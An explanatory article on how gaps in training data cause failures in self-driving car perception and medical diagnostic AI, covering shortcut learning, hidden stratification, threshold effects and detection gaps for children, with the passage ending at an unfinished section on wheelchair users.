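# Unrepresentative data in self-driving cars and medical diagnostic tools: how gaps cause failures, and how they are found and regulated

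## What does it mean for training data to be unrepresentative?

Self-driving systems and medical diagnostic tools learn from examples, called training data, and tend to perform worst on the people, places and situations missing from that data. Training data is unrepresentative when its mix of cases differs from the mix the system encounters in use, or when it has too few of some cases for the system to learn them. A coverage gap is a kind of person, place or situation that is missing or scarce in the data.

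Two hypothetical cases show how unrepresentative training data can cause failures. In the first, a company trains a car's software to recognise road workers using video from one dry, sunny city. The car later drives through heavy rain at night towards a worker in a dark hooded coat. Nothing in the training video looked like that, so the software classes the worker as a roadside post and the car does not slow down. In the second, a skin cancer tool was trained mostly on photographs of pale skin. A patient with dark skin photographs a melanoma on the sole of her foot, the tool rates it as low risk, and she puts off seeing a doctor. Both failures can happen without any error in the code, because the gap is in the training data.

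### Learning from some examples, testing on others

Much of this software relies on supervised learning, in which each training example has a label giving the right answer. The label on a street image might mark a pedestrian, and the label on a skin photograph might record the biopsy result. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. For each example, a training algorithm compares the model's answer with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this process many times. Cases that appear often in the data therefore affect the weights much more than cases that appear only once or twice. For cases that never appear, the model's output depends on which training examples they resemble.

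A model can also score well on its training examples by fitting their accidental quirks. This is called overfitting, and it is why developers hold some examples back for testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary defines test data as examples that developers keep from the algorithm throughout training, and adds that for medical products they should be independent of the data used to build and tune the model. *Datasets*, a page of Google's machine learning course, describes a hypothetical test set that lacks this independence. A spam filter reaches 99% precision on both training and test emails, but the test result is misleading because many of the test emails are duplicates of training emails.

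Testing a model on held-out examples catches overfitting but not coverage gaps, because developers usually shuffle and split a single collection of data. If the collection has no night scenes, the test set has none either, so the score is accurate for similar data but doesn't show how the model performs at night. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* describes splitting a single dataset this way as routine in radiology and calls the resulting score an unreliable indicator of how a model will perform in the clinic. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) makes the more general point that a model free of overfitting may still have learned a pattern that does not hold where people deploy it.

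*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* used data from 207,487 patients in 13 clinical datasets and found that the usual training and testing overstated accuracy by 20% on average, compared with results on outside data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which lost accuracy on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in area under the curve, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Shortcut learning* attributes its 20% to shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no reliable link to it elsewhere, such as the imaging protocol a hospital chooses for patients it already suspects have a disease. These figures therefore shouldn't be read as the damage done by missing patients.

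One partial precaution is to keep whole places out of the training data. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of difficult driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, includes some cities only in its test portion, so that a model is tested on streets absent from its training examples. However, all the scenes come from Waymo's own driving logs.

### Inside a driving system and a diagnostic tool

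A driving system traditionally works in three steps. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as cyclists and traffic cones, and their positions. Prediction estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed. Gaps in the training data can cause harm at any step. The software might fail to detect a child, detect her but predict that she will walk like an adult, or get both right but have no good manoeuvre for a lane half closed by roadworks. Xu and colleagues describe a recent shift in research towards end-to-end systems, in which one model maps raw sensor data directly to driving actions. These systems need fewer human labels for the intermediate steps, but the three-step design is easier to interpret and debug, which helps investigators find where a failure began.

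A diagnostic tool takes in an image or a set of measurements and produces a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. If the tool is well calibrated, the score can be read as a probability. In the FDA's example of a breast cancer model, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% score should have the disease.

Developers choose the threshold, which involves a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. If 100 people with cancer take a test and 80 of them score above the threshold, the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it correctly flags) is 80%. Lowering the threshold might raise that to 92%, but it would also flag more healthy people, who would then face needless scans or biopsies. Developers use data to choose the threshold too, so a coverage gap can distort the decision as well as the score.

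### Gaps in people, situations and equipment

The best-known gaps concern which people the data includes. Age, skin tone and sex can all change what a camera or scanner records, or what a disease looks like, and a dataset may have too few children, dark-skinned patients or women. Researchers look for such gaps by measuring performance separately for each subgroup of people or cases, because a system can perform well on average and still perform poorly on a small subgroup.

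Training data can also underrepresent certain situations. Waymo's categories of difficult driving include road closures around construction sites, uniformed people directing traffic, cyclists losing control, furniture and animals in the road, flooded roads and roadside fires. In medicine, the equivalent gaps are in the stage and severity of disease. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that datasets assembled by vendors may contain more cases that are obvious on an X-ray than a routine screening programme would find. A tool can perform excellently on those cases but poorly on faint early signs in people who feel well.

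Gaps in the data involving equipment and location are easier to overlook. Two hospitals can treat very similar patients and still produce different images because their scanners come from different manufacturers or their staff use different settings. A table of patients' ages and sexes would not show this difference. A similar problem arises with self-driving cars whenever a manufacturer changes a camera or starts service in a city with unfamiliar road signs.

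Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines it formally as a mismatch, caused by outside factors, between the joint distribution of images X and correct answers Y in the training data, P_tr(X, Y), and the joint distribution in the test setting, P_te(X, Y). This includes more than coverage gaps. A tool built in a specialist clinic where one patient in five has a disease faces a shift when it moves to a screening programme where one in 200 does, even if every type of patient appears in both. Shift can also develop over time as equipment and patients change, which the FDA calls data drift.

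*Causality matters* also observes that if nobody can assume anything about how the two distributions differ, learning from the training set is arguably pointless, since performance in use could be arbitrarily poor. In practice developers always assume something, for instance that a pedestrian in one city looks much like a pedestrian in the next. The assumption is often good, but where there is a coverage gap, nobody has checked it.

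### Why matching the population is not enough

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) shows that people use "representative" for at least two conflicting aims, so a faithful sample of the world is not necessarily the remedy for unrepresentative data. One aim is reflection, where every group appears in its true proportion. The other is coverage, where the data include enough of every relevant group, whatever its share of the population. The paper surveys 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a large machine learning conference in 2021. Of these, 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to reflection, and 10 simply asserted that their data were representative.

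A driving dataset that matches real traffic in proportion can still contain too few rare events. Xu and colleagues ran their selection rules over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, and the rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly three in ten of those, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about 2,000 miles. These miles represent the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what a system meets. A dataset of 10,000 miles in true proportion would hold about three such miles, which would have to cover floods, roadworks, fallen furniture and every other kind of rare event. The exact percentage depends on Waymo's rules for what counts as difficult, and it doesn't account for events that never occur where Waymo's cars drive.

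Even a very large dataset can contain too few rare cases. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged more than a dozen driving datasets into a collection of around a million question-and-answer examples, but still found too few rare cases to work with, such as those involving police officers, ships or geese.

Some tails are also artefacts of how people collected the data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) measured rarity using nuScenes, a well-established driving dataset. The method ranks types of scene from most to least common, counts down until it has covered 80% of the data, and treats the rest as long tail. Daytime alone accounts for 88% of the scenes, so night-time driving falls in the tail even though it is common on real roads.

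The obvious response is to over-collect rare cases. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of 20,000 driving clips, has no category for normal driving, and roadworks make up a large share of it. The paper acknowledges that this mix does not reflect routine driving, and it reports a check with roadworks capped at 20% of the training data to see whether one kind of scene was dominating the results.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard offer a way to put a number on coverage, borrowed from information theory. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each category in the data, then

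C = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

and a higher C means a more even spread. With logarithms to base 2, the 88% day and 12% night split scores about 0.53, and an even split scores 1. Now suppose that a quarter of real driving happens at night. The best miniature would be 75% day and 25% night, which scores about 0.81, so no dataset can be best on both counts. Nor is an even split free of cost, since averages computed from it no longer describe the world. A diagnostic tool trained on half sick and half healthy patients, for example, can give scores far too high for a population in which disease is rare, unless its makers recalibrate it.

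The formula covers only the categories that somebody thought to list. Balancing several categories at once is also difficult because some combinations have few examples. A dataset with many women and many patients over 80 may include very few women over 80 with dark skin. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose true distribution is unknown. Hospital records give at least a rough idea of the distribution of a hospital's patients, but the distribution of everything that might happen on a road is largely unknown. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) argues, in a study of skin cancer detection, that even a perfect sample of one population doesn't guarantee performance in a different one. A description of data as "representative" is therefore incomplete unless it names the population and the intended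 use.

### How each sector states its limits

Cars and medical devices both come with a statement of where they are supposed to work. For cars, this is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, including geography, time of day, environment and type of road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task, on a sustained basis, within a specific ODD. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it.

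A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) can be narrow. Standardland's dictionary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's briefing *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft regulations required manufacturers to describe weather, lighting, road characteristics and other road users as part of the ODD.

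The medical counterpart is the intended use, meaning the patients, disease and setting for which a device is authorised. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* explains that in US practice the intended use itself describes a device's general purpose, while the "indications for use" within it name the disease and the patient population. For example, software that predicts a delivery date from ultrasound images is indicated for women without a reliable estimated date, according to a February 2026 FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI*.

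A self-driving car has to detect for itself when a case falls outside the limits, whereas with a diagnostic tool that judgement commonly falls to a clinician reading the label. *Defining the operating environment*, safety guidance from the University of York, says developers must show that the vehicle detects when its operating conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing over to a driver.

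Neither statement lists what is in the training data. A system's ODD may include rain even though its makers recorded very little of it, and a tool for "adults" may have been trained on data from few adults over 80. The limits can also change over time. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that automated driving often starts as a small, low-speed service in one area and expands over a vehicle's life. Each expansion can introduce situations that the earlier data didn't cover.

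Three US agencies deal with the consequences. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, which for software are often carried out through over-the-air updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and issues recommendations, but it does not make rules. The FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that these include software that meets the legal definition of a device.

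## How does a gap in the data become a wrong decision?

### Training lowers an average

Training reduces the average error over all the examples, and each group of cases counts in that average according to its share of the total. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the overall error as a weighted sum:

overall error = (share of group A × error on group A) + (share of group B × error on group B) + …

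Suppose 95% of cases belong to group A, where the model is wrong 4% of the time, and 5% belong to group B, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. Halving group B's error, which might take months of data collection, lowers the overall error to 4.3%. Developers could get the same improvement by cutting group A's error from 4% to about 3.5%, which may well be easier because they have so many examples of group A. Training also reduces the error summed over all cases, so the many examples from group A largely determine how the model's weights change.

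Rolf and colleagues trained models on datasets of a fixed size while varying each group's share. For photographs of skin lesions, grouped by whether the patient was under 55, the overall error hardly changed across the middle range of age mixes, even though the error for each group could change considerably. The overall error rose sharply only when older patients made up less than a fifth of the training data. Someone who checks only the overall error could therefore miss that results for one group are getting worse.

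Developers can also count scarce examples more heavily, which is called reweighting. If a group makes up 5% of patients but 1% of the data, developers can count each of its examples five times. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting methods helped most when a group was nearly absent, but that a better mix of data helped more. Counting a few examples many times adds no new information about the group, and it exaggerates anything unusual about those few.

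### What more examples can fix

Each group has its own learning curve, which describes how the error on that group falls as its examples accumulate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, model it as

error = floor + c / nᵃ

where n is the number of training examples from the group, a sets how quickly the error falls, c is a constant, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. With a = 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the part of the error above the floor. The table shows three hypothetical groups, all with a 20% error at 500 examples.

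| Examples from the group | Floor 3%, a = 0.5 | Floor 15%, a = 0.5 | Floor 3%, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| 8,000 | 7.3% | 16.3% | 12.8% |

At 500 examples, these groups' error rates are indistinguishable, but sixteen times as much data removes almost two thirds of the error in one group and less than a fifth in another. Developers can roughly estimate which curve a group follows by training on subsets of different sizes. Rolf and colleagues' fits gave a value of *a* near 0.5 for simple photographs of animals and vehicles, but only 0.20 and 0.13 for skin lesions in older and younger patients. They warn against reading much into the exact values, because quite different curves can fit the same results.

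The shape of the curve also affects how much data to collect from each group. Early examples from a group reduce its error more than later ones, so even a developer who cares only about average error across the whole population may do best by giving small groups more than their population share of the data. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for groups that differ only in size, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(a + 1). With a = 0.5, a group making up 5% of the population should get about 12% of the data.

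To explain why some error remains however much data is added, Chen and colleagues split each group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular set of examples instead of another, and it shrinks as examples are added. Bias arises when the type of model is too simple or otherwise ill-suited to a group, so reducing it requires a different model. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available measurements. Suppose a tool for detecting heart attacks receives only a heart tracing, and some patients' heart attacks don't show up on the tracing. More tracings from such patients wouldn't help, but adding a blood test might. If the noise differs between two groups, equalizing their error rates requires either new measurements or deliberately making the model less accurate for one of them.

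Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns over $50,000. It missed high earners at different rates for men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Their fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four percentage points. They also used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. A group's share of the data alone is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for that group.

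Many current models start from a foundation model, already trained on a very large dataset, which developers then fine-tune (train further) on their own data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether the mix of subgroups still matters during fine-tuning. They built fine-tuning sets of a fixed size in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, the models did equally well on older patients whether the fine-tuning set contained no older patients or only older patients. On skin images, leaving out one of the source collections lowered accuracy on images from that source by almost 10%. The starting models had already been trained on some data from every subgroup, so these runs did not test complete absence. Models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, with larger effects.

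Their explanation is based on how a model represents images internally, as points in an abstract space. Examples from one subgroup also teach the model about another if images with the same diagnosis land in the same region whatever the patient's subgroup, but if the subgroups land in separate regions, each needs its own examples. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only a model's last layer. Let ε be the largest difference, across all regions, between the probabilities that images from two subgroups with the same diagnosis land in a given region. Changing the training mix can then change a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

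Alloula and colleagues also fine-tuned two radiology foundation models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, but balancing it by X-ray view or type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three percentage points. They acknowledge that the race comparison grouped patients only as white or non-white, so it could hide a problem for one ethnic group within the non-white category. Researchers still disagree about how often missing data explains measured differences between patients, and a later section covers this debate.

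### One threshold, different miss rates

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss far more disease in one of them if developers apply the same threshold to both. Suppose scores in group A average 0.70 for sick patients and 0.40 for healthy ones, while every score in group B is 0.10 lower, giving averages of 0.60 and 0.30. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10, a threshold of 0.55 would miss about 7% of sick patients in group A and 31% in group B. It would also wrongly flag about 7% of healthy people in group A but fewer than 1% in group B. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 for group B alone would cut its miss rate to about 7%.

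A coverage gap can lead to a wrong decision in two ways. A model trained on few sick patients from group B may learn only some of the signs of disease in that group, and so give sick patients in that group scores that are too low. If group B is also scarce in the data developers use to choose the threshold, they will in effect choose it based on group A's scores.

At a threshold of 0.5, Chen and colleagues' income model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. The margins of error overlap, so that difference is uncertain. The difference in false alarms, 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, is much clearer.

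Unequal miss rates don't prove that data is missing, however. Chen and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a model whose scores are well calibrated in each group cannot also have equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates, unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Where a disease is more common in one group than another, some of the difference would remain even if the data were complete.

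### Subsets that nobody labelled

All of this assumes that somebody knows which group each case belongs to. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens when nobody does, a problem it calls hidden stratification. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of case, and the common kinds largely determine the score.

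One example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Researchers examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present, and found that 80% had one. The model's area under the curve was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the model flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

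Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The overall score therefore mostly reflected the patients who needed the tool least. For a hospital that bought the tool to catch new cases, the relevant score would be the 0.77 for patients without a drain.

Scarcity contributes to hidden stratification but isn't the only cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures (38 of the 643 cases) and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures. On limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, however, a model did far better on images showing metal hardware than on those showing degenerative joint disease (0.98 against 0.76), although the joint disease was about four times as common. Hardware is easy to see, and the original labels had marked only 60% of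 the joint disease cases as abnormal. Adding more joint disease images with the same faulty labels would have helped little.

Recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories developers have on record. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models that answer written questions about images, using 6,048 items from ChestX-ray14. Two of them never reported a collapsed lung on any of the 432 X-rays that showed one. Missing all 432 would lower a model's overall accuracy by only about seven percentage points. An average can therefore still hide a total failure on one diagnosis in newer kinds of model, though this result doesn't establish that a gap in the training data caused the failure.

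### Shortcuts

The chest drain is also a shortcut. It predicts a collapsed lung very well in the training data, but doctors insert it after the diagnosis, so it can't help them make one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance dropped on ChestX-ray14 and on a second collection, CheXpert, when the test excluded images with drains. Researchers still use the example to develop remedies. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for instance, deliberately builds training sets in which 75% of collapsed lungs have a drain.

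Models often learn shortcuts because their training data lack a particular combination of features. A collection may include thousands of X-rays of collapsed lungs but very few without a chest drain. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups had few X-rays of infected patients, so they took their positive cases from one source and their negative cases from another. This accidentally created an extreme version of the problem, because any visible difference between the two sources then predicted the disease perfectly.

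DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its negative X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a single US hospital. Models trained on it scored highly on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

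To find out which image features the models were using, the team edited individual images. Radiographers place a small marker on each X-ray to show left or right, and its style differed between the two sources. In one pair of images, moving the marker from the positive X-ray onto the negative one multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds.

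The team also checked other explanations. Simpler models lost just as much performance, as did models tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it unlikely that the Spanish images were simply harder to classify. Using similar sources didn't solve the problem either, since models trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region also did badly elsewhere.

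Testing at another hospital, known as external validation, exposed these shortcuts because the markers differed there. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation can miss other shortcuts, such as a patient's sex, which their models could recognise at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could score well at both by relying partly on sex. There is little sign that these models harmed patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

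Careful collection appears to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That result does not rule out shortcuts based on other features, such as markers or posture. Newer models that combine images and language have a related weakness, according to the title of a November 2026 paper, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. If a model's answer stays the same after the lesion is erased, the model must be using something else in its place.

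### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

A wrong answer does less harm if the system signals that it is unsure, because a driver or doctor can then step in. Many models give no such signal on inputs unlike their training data. A standard classifier converts its internal scores into probabilities that add up to 100% across the categories it knows. If those categories are pedestrian, cyclist and post, it has to divide the 100% among them even when the object is a fallen tree. If its internal scores for the tree were 1, 0 and 4, it would report a 94% probability that the tree is a post.

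The probability a model assigns to its answer can rise as inputs become less like the training data. In a simple two-category model, the score used to calculate the probability grows in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary between the categories. A case at the edge of the training data with a score of 2 gets a probability of 88%. A case three times as far from the boundary in the same direction gets a score of 6 and a probability of 99.8%, although the training data contained nothing like it. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because developers measure calibration on data similar to the training data.

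Some systems include a separate detector that measures how far an input lies from the training examples and raises an alarm beyond a set distance. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that these detectors catch obvious outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how staff take an image, which can reduce accuracy without triggering the alarm. For example, a detector might catch a photograph of a cat among chest X-rays but miss a new scanner setting.

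Models that answer in sentences can make their errors more convincing. In an example from *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure*, a model shown an image of a collapsed lung replied that the lungs were "well-expanded" and that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. A doctor could easily take that detail as evidence that the model had examined the image closely.

### Why ordinary driving teaches little about danger

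Driving data is especially short of the cases that matter most. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call the difficulty of learning from very rare safety-critical events the "curse of rarity". In research on unbalanced image collections, common categories are typically about a hundred times as large as rare ones. Liu and Feng estimate that the ratio in driving may be a million to one.

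The preprint, Liu and Feng (2022), sets out the mathematics. At each training step, the algorithm averages the weight changes that a batch of examples suggests. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to safety on average, although each ordinary example still nudges the weights a little in some direction. These nudges cancel out only over very large numbers of examples, and in the meantime they drown out the rare informative ones. If ρ is the share of safety-critical events, then

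variance using all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the safety-critical events

If one example in a million contains a safety-critical event, an estimate from all the data is at least a million times as variable as one from the safety-critical examples alone. Only about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples would contain such an event. Collecting more miles is therefore a slow remedy on its own, because nearly all of them are ordinary driving.

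The factor of a million depends on strong assumptions. The formula ignores what ordinary driving teaches a system, such as what pedestrians look like and how traffic flows. It also assumes that ordinary and critical examples would change the model's weights by similar amounts, which Liu and Feng consider plausible mainly early in training. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Picking out the critical events is also harder than it sounds, because a system needs both crashes and near misses to learn what made the difference.

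Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *RCG* that crashes and near misses are still almost absent from the standard datasets of vehicle movements. They extracted 144 usable crash scenarios from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and used them to make simulated dangerous drivers behave more like real ones. Driving models trained against those simulated drivers succeeded 9.2% more often on average than models trained with earlier, hand-written definitions of danger. The comparison was in simulation, but it suggests that the realism of rare examples matters as well as their number.

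### How an error passes down the chain

In a driving system with separate steps, a perception error carries through to every later step. When the software classes the road worker in a dark coat as a post, for example, the prediction step forecasts that the object will stay still, and the planning step lets the car pass close to it at normal speed. Both steps work as designed, but the car passes close to a person who may be about to step into its path. If perception passes on only its top classification, the later steps also lack the information that "person" was a close second, so nothing prompts the car to slow down as a precaution.

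A self-driving car's predictions of what other road users will do can also have gaps. Liu and Feng point out that a system that underestimates how often people do dangerous things will be unprepared when they do, while one that overestimates it will drive too cautiously. If a behaviour occurs about once in a million cases, a tiny absolute error can make its estimated probability many times too high or too low.

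Newer designs change where errors build up. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys systems that learn a compressed internal model of the road and use it to predict what will happen next. Many of these systems combine prediction and planning instead of running them in sequence. But they often predict one step at a time, using each prediction as the input to the next, so small errors accumulate over longer predictions. The paper also notes that rare events and hostile manoeuvres remain sparse in real driving logs, which makes the predictions least reliable in the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

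## Which people on the road are detected less reliably?

Among the groups researchers have compared, the evidence of poorer detection is strongest for children. The best-known finding about people with dark skin largely disappeared in the revised study, and few datasets label wheelchair users. Most of the evidence comes from publicly available research software, so it is uncertain how far it applies to cars on the road.

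### Eight research detectors

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from public driving datasets. They labelled pedestrians by hand as child or adult and as male or female. For skin tone, they used existing labels, which were available for only one dataset, BDD100K. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these should have been fairly easy cases. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlapped the hand-drawn one by more than 50%.

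In the first preprint, the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults on average, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. They also missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones, a gap of 7.5 points. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported both gaps and gave the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause.

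The published version, retitled *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), has different results. The gap for children is 20.14 points. The gap for skin tone has shrunk to about 0.4 points, and the abstract no longer reports it.

In the first preprint, two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the skin-tone gap. Their miss rates were 31 and 28 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones, while the average gap across the other six detectors was about 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed exactly the same share of dark-skinned pedestrians, 38.78%, or 306 of 789. Such a match is odd for two different detectors and suggests a fault in the original data processing, although it doesn't prove one. In the revised results, YOLOX misses fewer than 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians at every level of image contrast. Whatever the cause of the original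 figures, the gap that the press release attributed to missing data was mostly not real.

In an earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K into two groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from lightest to darkest. The detectors they tested did worse on the darker group, and neither time of day nor occlusion (objects blocking the view) explained the difference. The two teams reached different conclusions from the same dataset, using different detectors. A single dataset is limited evidence for either conclusion, and a particular car could still have a detection gap that neither study would reveal.

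### Children

In the revised results, every detector still detects children less reliably than adults. The table groups these results by type of detector. One-stage detectors locate and classify objects in a single pass, while two-stage detectors first propose regions of the image to examine. The averages come from a run in which Li and colleagues used all the children and a random 80% of the adults.

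| Type of detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, one-stage (YOLOX, RetinaNet) | 13.5% | 43.4% | 29.9 |
| General, two-stage (Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN) | 5.1% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Pedestrian-specific (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN, PRNet) | 37.9% | 52.9% | 15.1 |

Which type of detector looks fairest depends on the measure. The pedestrian-specific detectors have the smallest percentage-point gap between their miss rates for children and adults, but only because they miss so many adults too. The two-stage detectors miss children about five times as often as adults, but they still miss far fewer children than any other type.

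Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. To check whether this imbalance had distorted their results, Li and colleagues cut the number of adults to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the original, and the detection gap between adults and children barely changed. This check covers only the test data. The team used detectors that other researchers had already trained, so the study can't show whether more children in the training data would have narrowed the gap.

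Darkness makes detection worse for everyone. In the first preprint's figures, the pedestrian-specific detectors missed an average of 29% of adults by day and 63% at night. They missed 49% of children by day and 80% at night, although the night figure rests on only about 70 children. The gap between children and adults, in percentage points, was therefore no wider at night for these detectors, whose overall results for children are the same in both versions of the study. The preprint reported that the average gap across all eight detectors grew from 22 to 27 points at night, but that growth came entirely from the general detectors, whose results the team later revised.

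In the preprint, the detectors missed about 20% of both men and women by day, but 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night. The published version still reports a significant gender gap at night.

Rain raised the miss rate for adults from 18% to 29% and for children from 39% to 51%, so the gap between them hardly changed. Every detector's miss rate for children in the rainy images is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that those images contain only about 20 labelled children.

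Li and colleagues explain the gap mainly by size. Children fill fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, which gives a detector less visual information. In their data, both children and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes. That fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap is due to size. A stricter test would compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image, because any remaining gap would have to come from other factors, such as body proportions, posture or a lack of training examples.

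Research on the nuScenes data, where children are a rare category, suggests that lidar alone isn't enough to detect children reliably, even though it measures distance with laser pulses and can therefore distinguish a small person nearby from a large one far away. Average precision scores detectors from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects of a given category without raising false alarms. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) retrained leading lidar detectors on every category, and the score for children was 0.1. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) combined lidar with a camera and raised the score to 32.1, compared with 89.2 for adults.

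These scores are less alarming than they look, because a detector that labels a child as an adult has still found a person. The 2023 paper suggests that this confusion is a large part of the problem, since a small child close to the camera can look like a tall adult further away. A car that makes this mistake would probably still brake for a child in its path, but it might predict that a child at the kerb will wait as an adult would. The usual nuScenes benchmark hides the problem by merging children, adults and police officers into one pedestrian category, where adults dominate the result.

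### Wheelchair users and other people with mobility aids

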